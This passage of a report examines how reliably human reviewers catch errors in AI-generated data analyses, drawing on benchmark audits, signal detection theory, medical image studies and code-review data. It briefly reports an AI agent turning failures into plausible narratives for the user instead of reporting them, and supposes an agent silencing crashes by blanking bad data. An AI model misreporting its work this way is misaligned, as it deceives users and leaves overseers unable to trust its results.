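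A shift toward errors of method could make reviewing harder. An employee can often catch a wrong variable by comparing the analysis with the question, but catching an unsuitable statistical test requires knowing what the test assumes. If most AI errors become errors of method, the closest human baseline may become the roughly 30% detection rate of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers, who were looking for methodological errors, rather than the 60% for spreadsheets. The comparison is rough because peer reviewers usually can't inspect the code, while an employee often can.

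The leading models also differ in the errors they tend to make. GPT-5.4's main problem was choosing the wrong methods, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose better methods but more often misjudged relationships between variables. These results don't fully agree with Yan and colleagues' audit, in which selecting the wrong data was the most common problem. This may be because Shi and colleagues told the models which dataset to use, while DS-STAR often had to find the right data among many files.

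### Human teams and AI runs on the same data

To separate the effect of the author from the effect of the task, researchers need people and AI systems to do the same analysis. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) builds on an earlier project in which 164 human research teams tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to an agent built on GPT-5.2, ran it 158 times and compared the choices that people and AI made at each step.

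To test whether the market had become more efficient, 34% of the human teams removed or limited extreme values, and 24% left out trades around the market's opening and closing. None of the 158 AI runs did either, and all of them estimated the change over time by fitting a linear trend. Only 36% of the human teams fitted a linear trend, while most of the other human teams averaged relative changes from one period to the next. About a third of the human teams used daily figures, compared with 1% of the AI runs. Other OpenAI models made similar choices.

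This is good evidence that an AI system's choices differ from people's on the same task, but a different choice isn't necessarily an error. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from what the human teams did, and at least one departure was an improvement. Some human teams reported enormous declines because they averaged daily relative changes and scaled them up to a year, which biases the result downwards. No AI run used relative changes. Menkveld, in a short post also titled *AI "Errors"*, calls this a benevolent AI error and accepts that treating the human results as a gold standard is debatable.

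O’Donovan (2026), in *AI “Errors”: Discussion slides*, suggests separating clear mistakes, such as coding errors and wrong units, from choices that are merely different. He also points out that repeated runs of one model are bound to vary less than the work of many researchers with different training and tastes. The agent might have considered extreme values if the prompt had asked it to, so the omission may be due as much to the instructions as to the model.

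One of the six results does look like a set of real mistakes. The hypothesis concerned the share of clients' trades that came from orders to trade at the market price. At least a tenth of the AI runs produced estimates that this share had grown by around 120% a year or more, which could not continue for long because a share cannot exceed 100%. Huang and colleagues also calculated the results that each run's recorded choices should have led to, and these all fell between −1.1% and −0.1% a year. The odd estimates must therefore have come from something other than those choices, probably errors in the code or the units. One human team also appears to have made a mistake, reporting a fall of 453% a year.

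Other work has found a smaller gap. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), Serafin Grundl gave AI systems and economists the same causal inference tasks, and their median estimates were generally similar. Huang and colleagues found similar medians for simple questions but mostly different medians for complex ones. In both studies, human results were more likely to be extreme than AI results.

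The narrow range of AI choices could matter more for review than which choices the AI makes. Human errors are spread over many types, so those that are hard to detect and those that are easy partly average out. If an AI system makes the same mistake in every analysis, the detection rate depends almost entirely on whether reviewers can see that mistake. Based on Anderson's table, the rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 58%.

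### Errors that stop the program

Some errors rarely reach a reviewer because the agent has already fixed them. When its code crashes, an agent typically reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Hasegawa and colleagues' agent can revise crashing code up to three times. It can make further revisions if the code runs but produces obviously defective output, such as a chart with no data. Huang and colleagues' agent keeps trying until the code runs and produces all the required results.

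*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) distinguishes grounding errors, such as guessing the wrong name for a column, from silent errors. A wrong column name usually stops the program, so the agent finds out and can correct it. The agent gets no such signal after a silent error, so most of the errors left for the reviewer are silent.

A reviewer's detection rate can fall even when the analysis has improved. Suppose an agent's first draft has ten errors, six of which crash the program, and a reviewer would catch 90% of the crashing errors and 40% of the silent ones. The detection rate on the draft would be 70%. If the agent fixes all six crashes before the review, only silent errors remain, and the detection rate drops to 40%. But the reviewer would then miss an average of 2.4 errors, compared with 3 in the draft.

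The filter may also create new silent errors. If a program crashes because it can't read some of the dates, an agent could get it running by replacing those dates with blanks, and the affected rows might then drop out of the results. Yan and colleagues' RADAR system, which checks an agent's operations against the data, guards against one version of this problem. When it repairs a failed database query, it rejects any repair that draws on different data from the original.

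However, human analysts also rerun their code until it works, and the wrong merges that Brodeur and colleagues found in published social science had survived that process. Spreadsheet errors are even more like the ones an agent leaves behind. Aurigemma and Panko note that they usually just produce wrong numbers, while programming errors often cause visible crashes. The manager's 60% is therefore already a detection rate for mostly silent errors, and the filter is no reason to lower it. The filter could be a reason to distrust the baselines for program code, because if inspectors read a program before anyone has run it, they find some faults that an agent would have removed.

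The errors that survive filtering may be the ones most like human errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models. The respondents found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten special cases, which resemble developers' own mistakes. A survey of 34 people's impressions is weak evidence, but it suggests that the mixes of AI and human errors could be more alike after filtering than before.

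Fabrication is the clearest exception. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied silent failures in a personal assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In the type Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turns an error into a plausible account for the user instead of reporting it. An honest analyst whose data fails to load doesn't normally write up results anyway. Yan and colleagues also needed a category for fabricated or unsupported data, which has no counterpart in Anderson's table. Because there is no human catch rate for this type of error, reweighting human catch rates can't account for it.

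### How well anyone knows the AI mix

There is reasonably good evidence that AI-generated analyses have a different mix of errors from human ones, but nobody can yet quantify the difference. Each benchmark study classifies errors in its own way, and none classifies human errors using the same categories. Human experts scored 0.768 on one of the benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, so they also got a fair amount wrong, and researchers could classify those mistakes using the five categories from the audit.

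Benchmarks also include only selected failures. Hasegawa and colleagues discarded questions on which four models all gave the same answer, because they wanted difficult ones. Yan and colleagues' audit covers only runs that scored zero, which leaves out partly correct answers. The manager's sales analyses may be more routine and may also fail in ways that no benchmark includes. Several of the failures in Wu's study came from quirks of the computing environment or jobs that nobody had set up properly.

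Any measured mix of error types will go out of date quickly, because companies change the software around their models as well as the models themselves. Yan and colleagues used the same language model in DS-STAR and RADAR, but RADAR's extra checks reduced wrong transformations from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%. Errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, so they rose from 42% of the silent errors to about 56%. A software update that adds a few checks could change the mix in the manager's office without anyone there knowing.

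If the manager estimates the mix from a log of the errors that staff find, types that are easy to catch will look more common than they are, because the log omits the errors that staff miss. Suppose there are 100 incorrect ranges and 100 wrong sums, and staff catch them at Anderson's rates of 57% and 17%. The log would list 57 incorrect ranges and 17 wrong sums, so incorrect ranges would seem to make up 77% of the errors instead of half.

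Litvak suggests estimating which errors are common in published papers by dividing the number of errors found by the share that reviewers usually catch. To use this correction, the manager would need catch rates for AI-generated work, which the manager lacks. The correction also fails completely for errors like the seven deletions that every system in Litvak's test missed, because an error that nobody catches never gets into the log, however common it is.

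## How often errors occur and how that changes what reviewers catch

A manager needs to know how often an AI system makes errors as well as which kinds it makes. Even if reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, they will miss more of them when the work contains more. The frequency of errors can also change the share that reviewers catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

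### What remains after review

Suppose an employee reviews 100 analyses, catches 60% of the wrong ones and never rejects a correct one. If 40 are wrong, the employee catches 24 and accepts the other 16 along with the 60 correct ones, so 21% of the 76 accepted analyses are wrong. If only 5 are wrong, the employee catches 3 and accepts the other 2 along with the 95 correct ones, so 2% of the 97 accepted analyses are wrong.

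For a base rate b and a detection rate D, the general formula is:

Share of accepted analyses that are wrong = b(1 − D) / (1 − bD)

In this example, the base rate matters more than the reviewing. Without any review, 5% of the work in the better batch is wrong, compared with 21% in the worse batch after review. To get the worse batch down to 2%, the employee would have to catch about 97% of the wrong analyses.

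### Sensitivity and criterion

That calculation assumes the employee catches 60% whatever the base rate. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, explains why this may not hold.

Every analysis arouses some suspicion in a reviewer. Perhaps a total looks slightly high, or there are fewer rows than expected. Wrong analyses arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The theory treats suspicion as a number, x. For correct analyses, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong analyses, the curve has the same shape, but its mean is higher by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"). This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity. At a d′ of 0 the reviewer can't tell wrong from right at all, and at 2 the curves overlap moderately. (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently,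 to mean the detection rate itself.)

The reviewer also needs a criterion, which is how much suspicion it takes to flag an analysis. Raising it produces fewer false alarms and more misses but doesn't change d′.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should flag an analysis whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. With d′ = 2 and a 50% base rate of errors, the threshold for flagging is halfway between the two means, at x = 1. The reviewer then flags 84% of wrong analyses and 16% of correct ones.

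At a 5% base rate, correct analyses outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so flagging makes sense only at levels of suspicion that are more than 19 times as common among wrong analyses as among correct ones. When d′ = 2, this ratio is e^(2x − 2) at suspicion level x, and it reaches 19 at x = 1 + ln(19)/2, or about 2.47. Only 32% of wrong analyses exceed that level.

The same calculation for other base rates gives these results:

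| Base rate | Wrong analyses caught | Correct analyses flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

The reviewer is equally good at distinguishing incorrect analyses from correct ones in every row, but the detection rate falls from 84% to 10% as errors become rarer. Accepted work is still less likely to be wrong, because the base rate of errors falls faster than the miss rate rises.

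The higher criterion also makes sense when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In 1,000 analyses, 5% of which contain an error, it produces 34 misses and 6 false alarms. A criterion of x = 1 would produce only 8 misses but 151 false alarms. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is x = 1 again, and the reviewer should catch 84% of the errors. A manager who sends the figures to a board of directors may weigh misses that heavily, but an employee who loses an hour to each false alarm may not.

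### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, in which untrained volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. False alarms became less common as misses increased, which is what would happen if the volunteers raised their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a tool.

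Wolfe thinks the criterion is an important part of the low-prevalence effect, but not all of it. People may also stop searching sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically spend less time searching images that don't contain one.

Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in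 the later session, and the other eight were each found by at least one.

The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so the radiologists may have had lower sensitivity in the clinic as well as a higher criterion. But with only 50 cancers, this difference could also be due to chance. The radiologists also knew during the session that they were in an experiment and no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

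The radiologists' detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, much less than the table's drop from 84% to 10%. They presumably consider a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary follow-up, so they had good reason not to raise their criterion as far. The table shows how far the detection rate could fall with no loss of ability, but it isn't a forecast.

Rarity should reduce detection less when errors are easy to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. This fits signal detection theory. With a d′ of 4 instead of 2, lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% reduces the ideal reviewer's detection rate only from 98% to 90%. Silent errors in an analysis are harder to notice, so a low base rate could reduce their detection more.

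Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce misses when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed more, although voting reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common.

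The difference follows from the arithmetic of majority votes. If three people are each independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is higher than p when p is above 0.5 and lower when p is below it. Students who each catch 48.9% of the cancerous cells alone would catch 48.4% by a three-person vote.

The problem comes from requiring a majority of reviewers to flag an error. Groups in Panko's 1999 spreadsheet experiment instead pooled the errors their members found, and they caught more than individuals did. A manager who adds reviewers should therefore follow up every flag, even those raised by only one reviewer, and accept more false alarms.

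### How often AI-generated analyses are wrong

Whether the prevalence effect matters for AI work depends on how often that work is wrong. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents produce 160 analyses of disputed questions, such as whether coffee affects health. The agents' instructions gave them opposing beliefs about the answers. An AI reviewer found major methodological errors in 14% of the analyses. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the 160 analyses without knowing that an AI had done the work. Three people judged each analysis, and a majority found a major error in 9 of the 40 (22%).

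These figures are the shares of analyses that reviewers flagged, which may differ from the shares that were actually wrong. Individual experts flagged 31% on average and often disagreed. If they caught 84% of the wrong analyses and also flagged 16% of the correct ones, a flagging rate of 31% would mean that only about 22% were wrong. On the other hand, the experts saw a summary of each analysis's design and not its code, so they could not have found errors such as a faulty join.

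Error rates are much higher on difficult benchmarks. In Yan and colleagues' audit, DS-STAR failed silently on 38% of all tasks. In Xu and colleagues' test of long series of requests, the best of five models answered 48% of requests correctly on average. The subject of the data made a large difference, with GPT-5.4 scoring 78% on education data and 11% on sports data.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, and benchmark designers look for tasks that are hard for models. So the manager's routine sales analyses probably have a lower base rate of errors, but these studies can't show how much lower.

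Longer analyses are also more likely to contain an error, because each step adds another chance of one. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, about 5% of five-step analyses contain an error, compared with about 40% of fifty-step analyses. These are the two base rates in the example at the start of this section, and the same AI system could produce both. Reducing e to 0.1% would lower the share of fifty-step analyses that contain an error to about 5%.

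Real analyses don't follow this formula exactly. An agent may correct an early mistake, and some mistakes don't affect the final result. But errors do carry forward. In Xu and colleagues' test, each request depended on about three earlier ones on average, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a series. Harder requests may explain part of that fall, since the agents also did worse when they had to revise or restore earlier work. More steps did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most steps of the five models but came third in accuracy.

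Long analyses also make it unclear which base rate a reviewer responds to. If each step in a fifty-step analysis has a 1% chance of error, about 40% of analyses will contain an error, but 99% of steps will be correct. A reviewer might stay alert because so many analyses are wrong, or relax because almost every step is right. The image experiments don't settle this, because their participants judged one image at a time.

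### Changing the criterion

Employers can influence how readily reviewers flag errors without changing the work under review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in other images and told participants the right answer after they responded to each of these. They varied how many of these feedback images showed cancerous cells.

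When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. When 50% were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer together. In both cases, participants were labelling the same kinds of images at the same base rate, so the feedback had changed how they judged the images.

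Epping and colleagues also asked some participants how likely each cell was to be cancerous, instead of asking for a yes or no. The averages of nine people's answers were too low. After a correction for each person's bias, about three-quarters of the cells that a group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous really were. A yes-or-no rule with a 50% cut-off would miss all of these cancerous cells, although the group had noticed that something might be wrong.

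The researchers then used the feedback images to correct the group's estimates:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the group's estimate, f is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the images with known answers. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, this correction reduced the groups' misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Nine people casting simple yes-or-no votes had missed 28%. Correcting only the individual estimates raised individuals' misses to around 60%. An office could ask its reviewers for probabilities too, but with three reviewers and a handful of known errors, it would have little data to estimate α and β.

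Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10%. The same people became less willing to call a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more willing when they weren't told. Their ability to tell blue from purple (d′) hardly changed in either case.

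Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. Levari and colleagues had earlier found the same broadening when people judged whether proposals for scientific experiments were unethical. Judging proposals is closer to reviewing an analysis than judging coloured dots is, and the finding suggests that a reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might start flagging trivial ones.

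Office reviewers usually get partial feedback. When they flag an analysis, someone checks it and soon discovers any false alarm, but a missed error may be discovered months later or never. This probably encourages a higher criterion for flagging. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* attributes the prevalence effect to people trying to make about as many misses as false alarms, and reports that misleading them about how many targets they had missed improved detection. With d′ = 2 and a 5% base rate, a reviewer who made equal numbers of misses and false alarms would catch about 52% of the wrong analyses, but a reviewer who never learns about misses can't aim for that balance.

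Such a reviewer could also underestimate the base rate. Suppose 20% of analyses are wrong and the reviewer starts with the criterion that suits this rate, catching 62% of the wrong analyses. The reviewer would then find confirmed errors in only about 12% of all analyses. A reviewer who took 12% as the true base rate would raise the criterion, catch only 51% of the wrong analyses, and see even fewer errors. If the reviewer kept adjusting, the detection rate would settle at about 43%.

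Rewards can help people detect rare targets, but perhaps not enough to overcome low prevalence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that giving different rewards for different targets improved detection of rare ones, compared with equal rewards. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn.

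Most of the remedies Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory failed. One that seemed to work was giving people a short burst of practice with common targets and full feedback before they searched for rare ones. Some evidence suggests this helps airport screeners. A manager could try something similar by having staff regularly check a few analyses with planted errors and telling them what they missed. If the errors came from real AI mistakes, the results would also give the manager a detection rate measured on AI work.

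### From images to reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, which is different from checking an analysis. A reviewer who recalculates a total and gets a different number has found a discrepancy without having to judge whether something looks wrong, so the criterion may matter less for that kind of check. But reviewers can't recalculate everything, so they still have to decide which numbers look suspicious enough to check. When errors are rare, they could therefore check fewer numbers, even if each check is as reliable as before.

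Some laboratory misses probably have no equivalent in an office. People who respond to one image after another sometimes press the wrong key in haste, and can catch these slips if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer. An employee who spends an hour on an analysis has plenty of chances to reconsider.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If the same is true of reviewing analyses, changing the criterion for flagging an error would not help much, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered doesn't suspect an error at all. Shorter sessions or more varied work might help more.

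The spreadsheet experiments are a weak test of whether reviewers detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The student spreadsheets with natural errors each had only about a quarter as many errors as Panko's 1999 spreadsheet, and the detection rate was only seven percentage points lower, but the kinds of error also differed. Each student in the natural-error experiment inspected only one spreadsheet, so they could not learn from experience that errors were rare, as an employee could after approving thirty correct analyses in a row.

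### Where AI systems make more errors than people

If an AI system makes more errors than the people it replaces, the prevalence effect should help reviewers catch them. Wolfe reports that when targets are very common, people miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms. AI systems do make more errors on some tasks. On one measure in Huang and colleagues' comparison, AI runs produced impossible results far more often than human teams did, and a reviewer who often sees such results has good reason to be suspicious.

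But this helps only if the manager's baseline comes from human analyses in the same office. The published 60% comes mostly from experiments in which every spreadsheet contained errors. Errors are much less common than that even in the work of an AI system that gets 40% of its analyses wrong. The prevalence effect would therefore tend to make reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in AI work than in those experiments, even when the AI makes more errors than people doing the same work.

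The mammogram study gives a rough idea of how much detection might worsen. In signal detection terms, the fall from 88% to 70% is a shift of about 0.65 standard deviations. The same shift would lower a 60% detection rate to about 35%. Reviewing spreadsheets differs from reading mammograms, and the radiologists' base rate fell a long way, from 50% to 1%. The calculation therefore shows only that an effect of a size seen in practice could move the manager's detection rate well outside a ten-point margin around the baseline.

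The harm from overestimating the detection rate depends on how many analyses are wrong. If reviewers catch 35% of wrong analyses instead of the expected 60%, they miss about one more per 100 analyses when 5 are wrong, and ten more when 40 are wrong. The prevalence effect is likely to be strongest when errors are rare, which is also when an overestimate leads to the fewest extra misses. Even one extra miss could be serious, though, if it could lead the firm to close a profitable branch.

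## How much there is to review

The detection rates so far describe work that somebody reviewed. The effective detection rate also counts the errors in work that nobody opened. It is the share of the work that people review multiplied by the detection rate on that share:

E = c × D

Here E is the effective detection rate, c is the coverage and D is the detection rate on the reviewed work. The formula assumes that reviewed and unreviewed work contain errors equally often.

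Suppose an employee has ten hours a week to review ten analyses and catches 60% of the errors in them. Coverage is 100%, so the effective rate is also 60%. An AI system then raises the output to fifty analyses a week, but the employee still has ten hours. If the employee reads ten analyses properly, coverage falls to 20% and the effective rate to 12%. With two errors in each analysis, the employee now misses 88 errors a week instead of 8.

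The employee could instead spend twelve minutes on each of the fifty, which would cover them all but at an unknown detection rate. This is the better choice if a twelve-minute reading catches more than 12% of errors, which depends on how detection increases with time. If a reviewer has the same chance of noticing each remaining error in every minute, someone who finds 60% in an hour would find about 17% in twelve minutes, so the shorter readings would catch more errors overall. But if the reviewer needs the first ten minutes to work out what the analysis is about and what the columns mean, only two minutes remain for finding errors, and the reviewer would catch about 4%.

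Choosing what to read also helps. If the employee can pick out ten analyses that contain 40% of all the errors, reading those properly catches 24% of them all instead of 12%.

A firm would have the same problem without AI if it hired enough analysts to produce fifty analyses but added no reviewers. AI just makes such an increase in output easier. Even if the 60% baseline held exactly for the analyses that the employee reads, it would badly overstate the share of all errors that the employee catches.

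### Pace and fatigue

Software engineers have long limited how much code people inspect at once. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, advised teams to meet for no more than two hours at a time, because error detection tends to decline after that and recover after a period of other work. Aurigemma and Panko put the limit for one session at about 100 statements, but Fagan's teams inspected operating-system code at about 150 lines an hour, or 300 lines in a two-hour session.

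They went through ordinary business programs four to six times faster. In one such program, at the insurer Aetna, inspections still found 82% of the errors known after six months of use. The right pace therefore depends on the work, and reviewers can probably read a routine sales summary faster than a demand forecast.

Fagan also had each participant study operating-system code before the meeting, at about 125 lines an hour. This preparation took longer than the inspection itself and turned up far fewer errors. This suggests that understanding someone else's work takes up much of a reviewer's time, a situation in which skimming does badly.

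Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. The pace of review affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after adjusting for their ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code.

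For spreadsheets, the best evidence on coverage comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, with 13 professionals and 34 students. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. The share of cells people inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Part of that link is automatic, because editing a cell counted as inspecting it.

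Reviewers often looked at a cell without correcting its error. One formula tested whether spending exceeded 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell twice, but only 38% corrected it. The professionals took 28 minutes on average and corrected 72% of the errors, while the students took 36 minutes and corrected 58%. Faster reviewers may simply be better ones, so the concern for the manager is what happens when the same person has to speed up.

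Attention can fade even within a short review. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) asked 106 developers to review five files of about 50 lines each. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. For one defect, the odds of detection were 64% lower when its file came last. If 60% of reviewers would catch that defect in the first file, about 35% would catch it in the last. The position of the other defect made no difference.

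The best data on how detection changes over a working day come from medicine. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists had read in their normal work. The radiologists found polyps or cancer, later confirmed, in 12.3% of the scans they read first in a day but in only 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. About 90% of the growths they reported and followed up were real, however many scans they had already read. Detection fell both at the hospital where they sped up during the day and at the one where their pace stayed the same, which suggests that fatigue matters as well as haste. The study was observational, though, and some scans may have been read first because they looked urgent. Obaro and colleagues also cite studies of colonoscopy that found little or no such decline.

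If the detection rate of the manager's employee fell by the same proportion, it would go from 60% in the morning to about 37% by the fifth analysis. This is only a rough estimate, but the 60% rate was measured in short sessions, which could not have shown such a decline.

Professional inspectors allow an average of 50 hours per person for a spreadsheet, 250 times the twelve minutes the manager has for each of the fifty analyses. Aurigemma and Panko also cite estimates from other firms that range from 25 hours to several hundred. Those spreadsheets are presumably much larger than a weekly sales analysis, but probably not 250 times larger.

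### Who reviews the changes that coding agents make

The effect of volume is best documented in software, because code-hosting websites record reviews. Developers, and now coding agents, propose a change by opening a pull request, which others can comment on before someone merges it into the program.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's, so the 61% figure doesn't by itself show that people review AI work less often than human work.

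Other AI systems also did many of the recorded reviews. By Duma and colleagues' figures, people took part in reviewing only 16% of all the agents' pull requests. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, that share was about 30% for agents' requests and 31% for people's. The low overall figure therefore has more to do with which projects use agents heavily than with how people treat an agent's work when they see it.

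People's comments in those reviews did differ. About a quarter of their comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% of their comments on human requests. The records also omit anyone who read a change carefully and merged it without commenting.

Other counts vary widely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, in five projects, another account reviewed or commented on 89% of agents' requests and 95% of people's.

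*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 79% of a sample of 364 merged pull requests from agents had no visible exchange with a reviewer and no edits by one. Human intervention varied widely by tool, occurring in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex.

Coverage may also be changing quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human requests. But for 40% of agents' requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite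 trend, in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

When people do discuss an agent's code, they seem to spend slightly more effort on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human code. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The comparison also leaves out every change that people approved without commenting, since those changes produced no conversation. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely, or just that the code needed more explaining.

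Reviewers give each file less attention when a change is large. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file getting any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Yet later bug fixes touched 57% of the files in first position and 62% of those in thirtieth, a much smaller difference. Comments are evidently a poor measure of how many errors reviewers prevent. Later bug fixes are also a poor measure, because they touch more than half of all files.

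### What reviewers report

A survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries helps to explain why an AI-written change can take longer to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when generated code arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or a person who answers for it. A human author would normally have done that work before asking for a review.

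In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), the same researchers report that 61% of respondents wanted more evidence before approving AI-written changes than before approving human-written ones. Respondents were also more likely to say they would run AI-written code themselves or rewrite part of it as a check. If reviewers do this in practice, each item will take longer to review while the number of items grows. Coverage would then fall faster than in the simple example, although the detection rate on the items they review might rise.

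Many developers don't thoroughly read the code that AI tools write for them. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software developers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. About half of those with eight or more years' experience read every line, compared with roughly a tenth of the rest. Those who read more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. These answers are self-reported, and careful readers may notice more of the bugs they accepted, which would hide part of the benefit of careful reading.

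### From software to data analysis

The manager can't use these percentages as estimates of coverage. Many agents send pull requests to open-source projects, where maintainers can leave them unmerged, but the manager's staff asked for their analyses and want to use them. An unread analysis also probably has fewer chances to be corrected later than an unread pull request. Software projects often run automated tests on changes nobody has read, and users complain when something breaks. A one-off sales analysis may have no tests, and a silent error in it may never cause a complaint.

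The dispute over who counts as a reviewer does carry over. An employee who asks an AI system for an analysis, reads the answer and forwards it has in some sense reviewed it, but with the same understanding of the question they had when they wrote the request, so they are unlikely to notice if the request was wrong. A log that lists 100% of analyses as "approved" would not show whether the reviewer was also the requester, or whether they spent an hour reading or a minute.

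### When many analyses share one mistake

The formula for the effective detection rate treats every error as separate, but analyses from one model may repeat the same mistake. In Huang and colleagues' study, for example, none of the 158 AI runs limited extreme values. Such repetition can greatly help reviewers, who can correct every copy after finding the mistake once.

Suppose all fifty analyses double-count by adding a table's total row to the rows it already sums, and a reviewer has a 17% chance of noticing this in any one analysis, the rate for a similar error in Anderson's experiment. If each analysis instead had its own unrelated error, with the same chance of being noticed, reading ten analyses would catch 3.4% of the errors on average (20% × 17%). When the error is shared, noticing it once would let someone fix all fifty analyses. If the readings are independent, the chance of noticing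 it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%.

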